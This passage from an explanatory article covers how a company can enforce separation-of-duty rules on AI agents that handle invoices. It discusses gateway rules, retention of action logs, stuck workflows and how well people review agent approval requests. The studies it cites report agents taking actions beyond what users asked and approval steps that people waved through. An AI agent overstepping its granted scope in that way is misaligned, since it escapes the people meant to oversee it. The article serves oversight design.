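- The events would last until the company closed the invoice, and a change of rules would leave them in place.
- The engine would authorise one request at a time for each invoice, as it now does for each session.
- Events from other gateways, other accounts and the accounts system's own screen would go into the same history.

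The gateway would also have to keep different companies' invoices apart, since two customers may each have an invoice 17.

AWS plans to add rules to Dogwood for systems of several agents, covering handoffs and locks, which might eventually meet some of these needs. Its recent releases have dealt more with where the rules run. They include the Dogwood Local Engine and Strands Box, a sandbox for agents that uses Dogwood. A company could also build its own history of actions around the open-source language, but AWS warns against using the original reference interpreter in production. InfoQ adds that the company would need trusted timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage.

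#### Two workarounds

A company could get part of the way with the existing gateway by putting a trusted service in front of it. AWS doesn't describe this arrangement, but the documented features seem to allow it. The service authenticates each agent, then calls the gateway under its own single identity. It uses `invoice-17` as the session ID for every request about that invoice, and adds the verified name of the responsible person to each call as an argument called `actor`. The first rule then needs one more condition:

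```
input.actor: context.input.actor
```

Now all the events on invoice 17 are in one history, and the ban applies only to the person who entered the invoice. The second rule needs no change. If Ben enters the invoice, the gateway finds an entry and lets Cho pay but refuses Ben. This is the full invoice rule, and Ana can no longer get around it by changing the session ID.

The agents must be able to reach the gateway only through the service. The service also has to check people's roles, because it is now the gateway's only caller. The 24-hour limit and the loss of history after a policy change remain, so the arrangement suits invoices that the company enters and pays on the same day.

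For slower work, the accounts system can keep the history. The company adds a tool, `check_invoice`, which looks up who entered the invoice and returns `may_authorise` as true or false for the person asking. The gateway permits a payment only if that person's session contains a "true" answer for the same invoice from the last 30 seconds. Ben's entry can be a month old, because the gateway checks only for the recent answer.

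Someone could still change the invoice during those 30 seconds, so the accounts system should repeat the check when it makes the payment. The accounts system then enforces the separation of duty itself, and the gateway rule only stops some forbidden payments earlier.

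## The cost of enforcement: storage, privacy, delay and blocked work

A company that keeps its own history of each invoice isn't bound by the 24-hour limit on AWS's gateway. But it has to protect the personal data in that history and deal with invoices that its rules leave stuck, both of which are bigger burdens than storing the history.

Suppose the company's agents make a million tool calls a day, and each takes one kilobyte to record. The log grows by 1 gigabyte a day, or 365 gigabytes a year, so a single large hard drive could hold ten years of it. One kilobyte is a reasonable guess because Shah and Kathrotia's records of actions averaged 711 bytes, not counting the full text of the arguments, which is stored separately.

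Agents that work by looking at a screen need far more storage. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that the screenshots from a thousand steps take up hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes. At that rate, a million steps a day would produce hundreds of gigabytes to terabytes.

To decide a request, the monitor needs only the principal, action, invoice and time of each earlier step. A timestamped entry for a principal and an invoice takes about 40 bytes, and the action adds 8 more. Most tool calls only read data or have nothing to do with invoices. If the company handles 10,000 invoices a day with three steps each, only 30,000 of the million calls add an entry:

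| | Full log | Decision table |
|---|---|---|
| New entries per day | 1,000,000 | 30,000 |
| Size of an entry | 1,000 bytes | 48 bytes |
| Growth per day | 1 gigabyte | 1.4 megabytes |
| Total for 45 days | 45 gigabytes | 65 megabytes |

The company still needs the full log to investigate errors and to rebuild the table.

The table has to keep entries for weeks because invoices stay open much longer than agent sessions last. Ana's session may end two minutes after she enters invoice 17. Ben can't verify it until the goods arrive, perhaps a week later, and Cho might not pay it until it falls due after 30 days. A dispute with the supplier could add another month. By then the company may have restarted Ana's agent many times or moved it to a new model. The monitor should therefore keep her entry until the invoice closes.

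### Keeping evidence and deleting personal data

An invoice for an employee's physiotherapy may contain the employee's name, the treatment and the clinic's bank account. If an agent passes these details to `enter_invoice` and the log keeps every argument, the company has a second copy of them outside the accounts system. InfoQ notes that anyone who runs Dogwood needs a retention policy for this reason.

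EU law limits how long a company may keep such data, but can also require it to keep logs. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to process only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than that purpose requires. Under the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use a high-risk AI system must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly data protection law, set a different period. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* describes the matching duty for companies that provide these systems.

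The log duties are not yet in force. They were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment published in July postponed them:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR limits on collecting and keeping personal data | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act logs for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
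| AI Act logs for AI in products under existing safety laws, such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment published on EUR-Lex exempts systems already in use on the relevant date unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

An agent that only pays suppliers would probably not count as high-risk. National tax and accounting laws may still require its owner to keep the invoices for years, but they don't necessarily require a copy of every tool call.

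#### Separating the content from the decision record

A company can meet most of these demands by storing the content of a call separately from the record needed to make a decision. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing fixed identifiers as *keyed hashes* and keeping any full text in an encrypted or access-restricted store.

A keyed hash is a fingerprint that nobody can compute without a secret key. The key matters because an ordinary hash of a short value is easy to reverse. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, so a computer can hash them all and look for the match.

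With the key, the monitor can test whether two values are equal, for example whether Cho is paying the same account that Ben verified. It can't tell which of two hashed amounts is larger, so a rule about payments above $5,000 needs the amount itself or a separate yes-or-no field.

This separation also solves a problem with hash chains. Deleting an event from a chain looks like tampering. If the event contains only a hash of the arguments, the company can delete the physiotherapy details from the other store and the chain still passes every check. The price is that an auditor can confirm that Ana entered invoice 17 but can no longer read what she entered. A company should therefore set a different deletion date for each kind of record:

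| Record | What it contains | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision table | Principal, action, invoice and time | When the invoice closes |
| Event log | The same fields, with hashes of the arguments and result | When audits no longer need it and any legal minimum has passed |
| Content store | Full arguments and results | When no dispute, audit or legal duty requires the details |

If Ana is a person, a record of her work is personal data, and replacing her name with a keyed hash doesn't change that while the company can still link the hash to her. Shah and Kathrotia point out that a hash also can't replace a screenshot that someone will need to look at. They suggest storing only the relevant part of the image or blacking out personal details first.

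### When nobody can finish an invoice

Rules that stop fraud can also stop honest work. Suppose a company applies the object-based rule, so each step on an invoice needs a different person, and grants these permissions:

| Step | Who may do it |
|---|---|
| Enter | Ana, Ben |
| Verify | Ana |
| Authorise | Ben, Cho |

Ana asks to enter invoice 17. She has permission and nobody has acted on the invoice yet, so the monitor allows it. But only Ana may verify invoices, and she can't verify this one because she entered it. The invoice is now stuck, even though the monitor applied the rule correctly.

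*Look-ahead checking*, as in Bertino and colleagues' planner, prevents this by testing whether people with permission would still be available for the remaining steps. The monitor refuses Ana's request to enter the invoice because nobody would be left to verify it. It allows Ben's request because Ana could then verify the invoice and Cho could authorise it.

If Cho is on leave, no arrangement works, because the three steps need three people and only two are available. Look-ahead can reveal this early, but somebody still has to find a third person.

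The general problem, called the *workflow satisfiability problem*, is to decide whether every step can be completed without breaking a rule, given who is allowed to do each step and which steps need different people or the same person. *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems* (dos Santos and Ranise, 2017) reviews 78 publications on it. The problem is hard in general (NP-complete), but for common rules the difficulty comes mainly from the number of steps, which is usually small, and much less from the number of people. Some methods check a workflow before it starts. Others check each request during the work, and these run faster if the software computes the possible solutions in advance.

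The object-based rule is one of the easy cases, because assigning each step to a different person is a standard matching problem that software solves quickly. A company can also rule out blockages by counting the people available for each step. If at least three available people are allowed to do each step of a three-step invoice, nobody can block the invoice by taking the wrong step, because at most two of them can have acted already.

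Look-ahead depends on an accurate list of who is available. If the monitor counts Cho as available while she is on leave, it will let Ben enter an invoice that nobody can authorise. Dos Santos and Ranise describe *resiliency* checks, which test whether the work could still finish if a certain number of people were absent.

### Waiting, reassigning and overriding

When an invoice is stuck, the company can wait, give the step to someone else, override the rule or ask a person to approve an exception. Dos Santos and Ranise see a conflict between compliance and business continuity. Giving someone an extra permission departs from the original policy, while cancelling the work stops the business.

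| Remedy | Main cost | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Late payment | The approval goes out of date, or the software loses the step |
| Reassign | Work for administrators | The new person or agent isn't independent |
| Override | A weaker rule | Staff come to rely on it |
| Ask a person | Time and attention | Careless approval |

Waiting for approval holds an agent up very little, because it can do other work in the meantime. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the full details of a call that needs approval and gives the agent a reference number. Once someone approves the call, the system resumes it with the saved details, so the arguments can't change while the call is waiting.

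Paused work may never resume. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested this with CrewAI, a framework for building agents. In 336 of 672 approved cases, CrewAI recorded the approval but never ran the approved step. The business data was intact, but the scheduler no longer treated the step as unfinished. After the researchers repaired the scheduling, all 672 cases finished. A company should keep a list of approved steps that haven't run, and alert someone when one has waited too long.

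Circumstances can also change during the wait. In *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, Bhadane, Yerramsetti and Gupta (2026) replayed 42 scripted cases, and in 15 of them a later change made an approval invalid. Their system stopped 14 of the affected actions in time and had to compensate for one that had already taken effect. Because they wrote the cases themselves, these numbers don't measure how often this happens in practice. Still, the longer an invoice waits, the more important it is to check the approval again at payment.

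**Reassigning** work goes best if the company plans for it. Bertino and colleagues give each task to the most junior suitable role by default, and to a senior one only when no junior is available. This tends to keep supervisors free for the steps that only they can do. An absent employee can also delegate a permission to a colleague, though some of the designs in dos Santos and Ranise's survey allow this only if the work could still be finished afterwards.

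Reassigning work among agents can look easier than it is, because an administrator can create a new credential in seconds and a company never needs to run out of principals. The look-ahead check should count accountable parties rather than credentials. Otherwise it will treat Ana and a copy of Ana as enough to finish invoice 17. Researchers have long studied the smallest number of users who can complete a workflow, on the assumption that each extra user costs a salary. Extra agents cost very little, but independent judgement is still scarce, because it requires a reviewer who answers to someone else and can check different evidence.

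When no assignment of people to steps satisfies every rule, *The Bi-Objective Workflow Satisfiability Problem and Workflow Resiliency* (2015) proposes giving each kind of breach a penalty and choosing the plan with the lowest total. Suppose Ana has entered invoice 17, Ben has verified it, and Cho falls ill on the day payment is due. The company could let Ana authorise the payment, which breaks the separation of duty. It could instead use Dan, a purchasing officer who doesn't normally have permission to authorise payments. If the company sets the penalty for the first breach at 10 and the second at 3, the software will propose Dan, and three people will still have handled the invoice.

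The company sets the costs by its own judgement, and the calculation can't correct for bad judgement. The override should apply only to invoice 17 and expire the same day, so that Dan doesn't keep the permission.

### How carefully people approve

Asking a person is the most common remedy, and researchers have measured how well it works. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each from an agent. Half the requests were harmful. In one scenario, the agent wants to send a file to the company's auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient, but the agent has copied raw invoice rows into the file, and the user had allowed it to send only totals. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

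| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

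A history of actions therefore seems to help people as well as monitors, though people take longer to read it. The difference between the last two screens could be chance. Even with the best screen, the volunteers approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. They were unpaid and recruited on social media, so trained finance staff might do better.

At 33.2 seconds each, approving 10,000 payments a day would take about 92 hours, the full working day of more than 11 people. If the monitor handled the ordinary cases and sent people only the 1% of payments that were stuck, their reviews would take about 55 minutes a day.

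People may also review requests more carefully when there are fewer of them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But when Anthropic tested people on dangerous commands, they stopped only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, as Hyrax reports. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and spotting dangerous commands is different from spotting false invoices, but the decline over a session suggests that people who approve hundreds of invoices may also become less careful.

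Some users let agents act without asking for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports and found 80 in which users had done this. Some accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that users may approve requests repeatedly because they are tired or need to keep working, rather than because they trust the agent more.

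Letting people set rules in advance does not necessarily help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. About 40% of these excessive actions went ahead when people decided on each action individually, compared with about 60% among people who had first written their own rules. The rule-writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the excessive actions reached them as prompts, which they approved. The rule that nobody may pay an invoice they entered avoids this weakness, because the monitor refuses the payment without asking anyone.

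A company can test whether its reviewers check what they approve. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also suggests planting incorrect proposals that the system will block before they take effect. For example, the company could occasionally send Ben an invoice for goods that never arrived and see whether he notices. The test works equally well if Ben is an agent.

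### Naming objects and testing rules

Finally, staff must spend time keeping the rules working. A rule about an invoice works only if every tool uses the same name for that invoice. If Ana enters an invoice as "17" and then pays it as "0017", a monitor that compares the text will not find her earlier action. The accounts system should therefore convert every version of the number to one identifier before the monitor checks the rule.

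Tool names need the same care. If a supplier's update renames `enter_invoice` to `create_invoice`, a ban that looks for the old name will stop working without any error message. One safeguard is to refuse calls to any tool that nobody has yet classified.

Someone also has to label each new tool with the types of action it can perform. Yan tested whether a language model could assign these labels from tools' names, descriptions and input formats. On 100 unseen tools, the model chose exactly the same set of action types as human reviewers for 69%, and the same main action for 90%. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so ordinary ones may be easier. A model could save time by proposing labels, but a person should check every tool that can change an invoice or move money.

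Testing the rules takes less work, because there are few basic cases. If three people hold all the permissions for a three-step invoice, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to divide the steps among them. The object-based rule should allow the 6 in which each person does one step and block the other 21. The history-based rule should block only the 3 in which one person does every step. Software can run all 27 cases in a copy of the system whenever someone changes a rule, role or tool. Tests should also cover corrections, failed calls and simultaneous requests.

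The tests have to run the workflow, because reading its design can miss serious faults. Deng and colleagues compared what happened after "approve" and "reject" in 59 public workflows for n8n, a tool for automating office tasks. Four carried out the action even after a rejection. Three never checked the reviewer's answer, and the fourth followed its path for rejected requests but set the status to "Approved" at the end. All four contained an approval step, so a check that only looked for one would have passed them.
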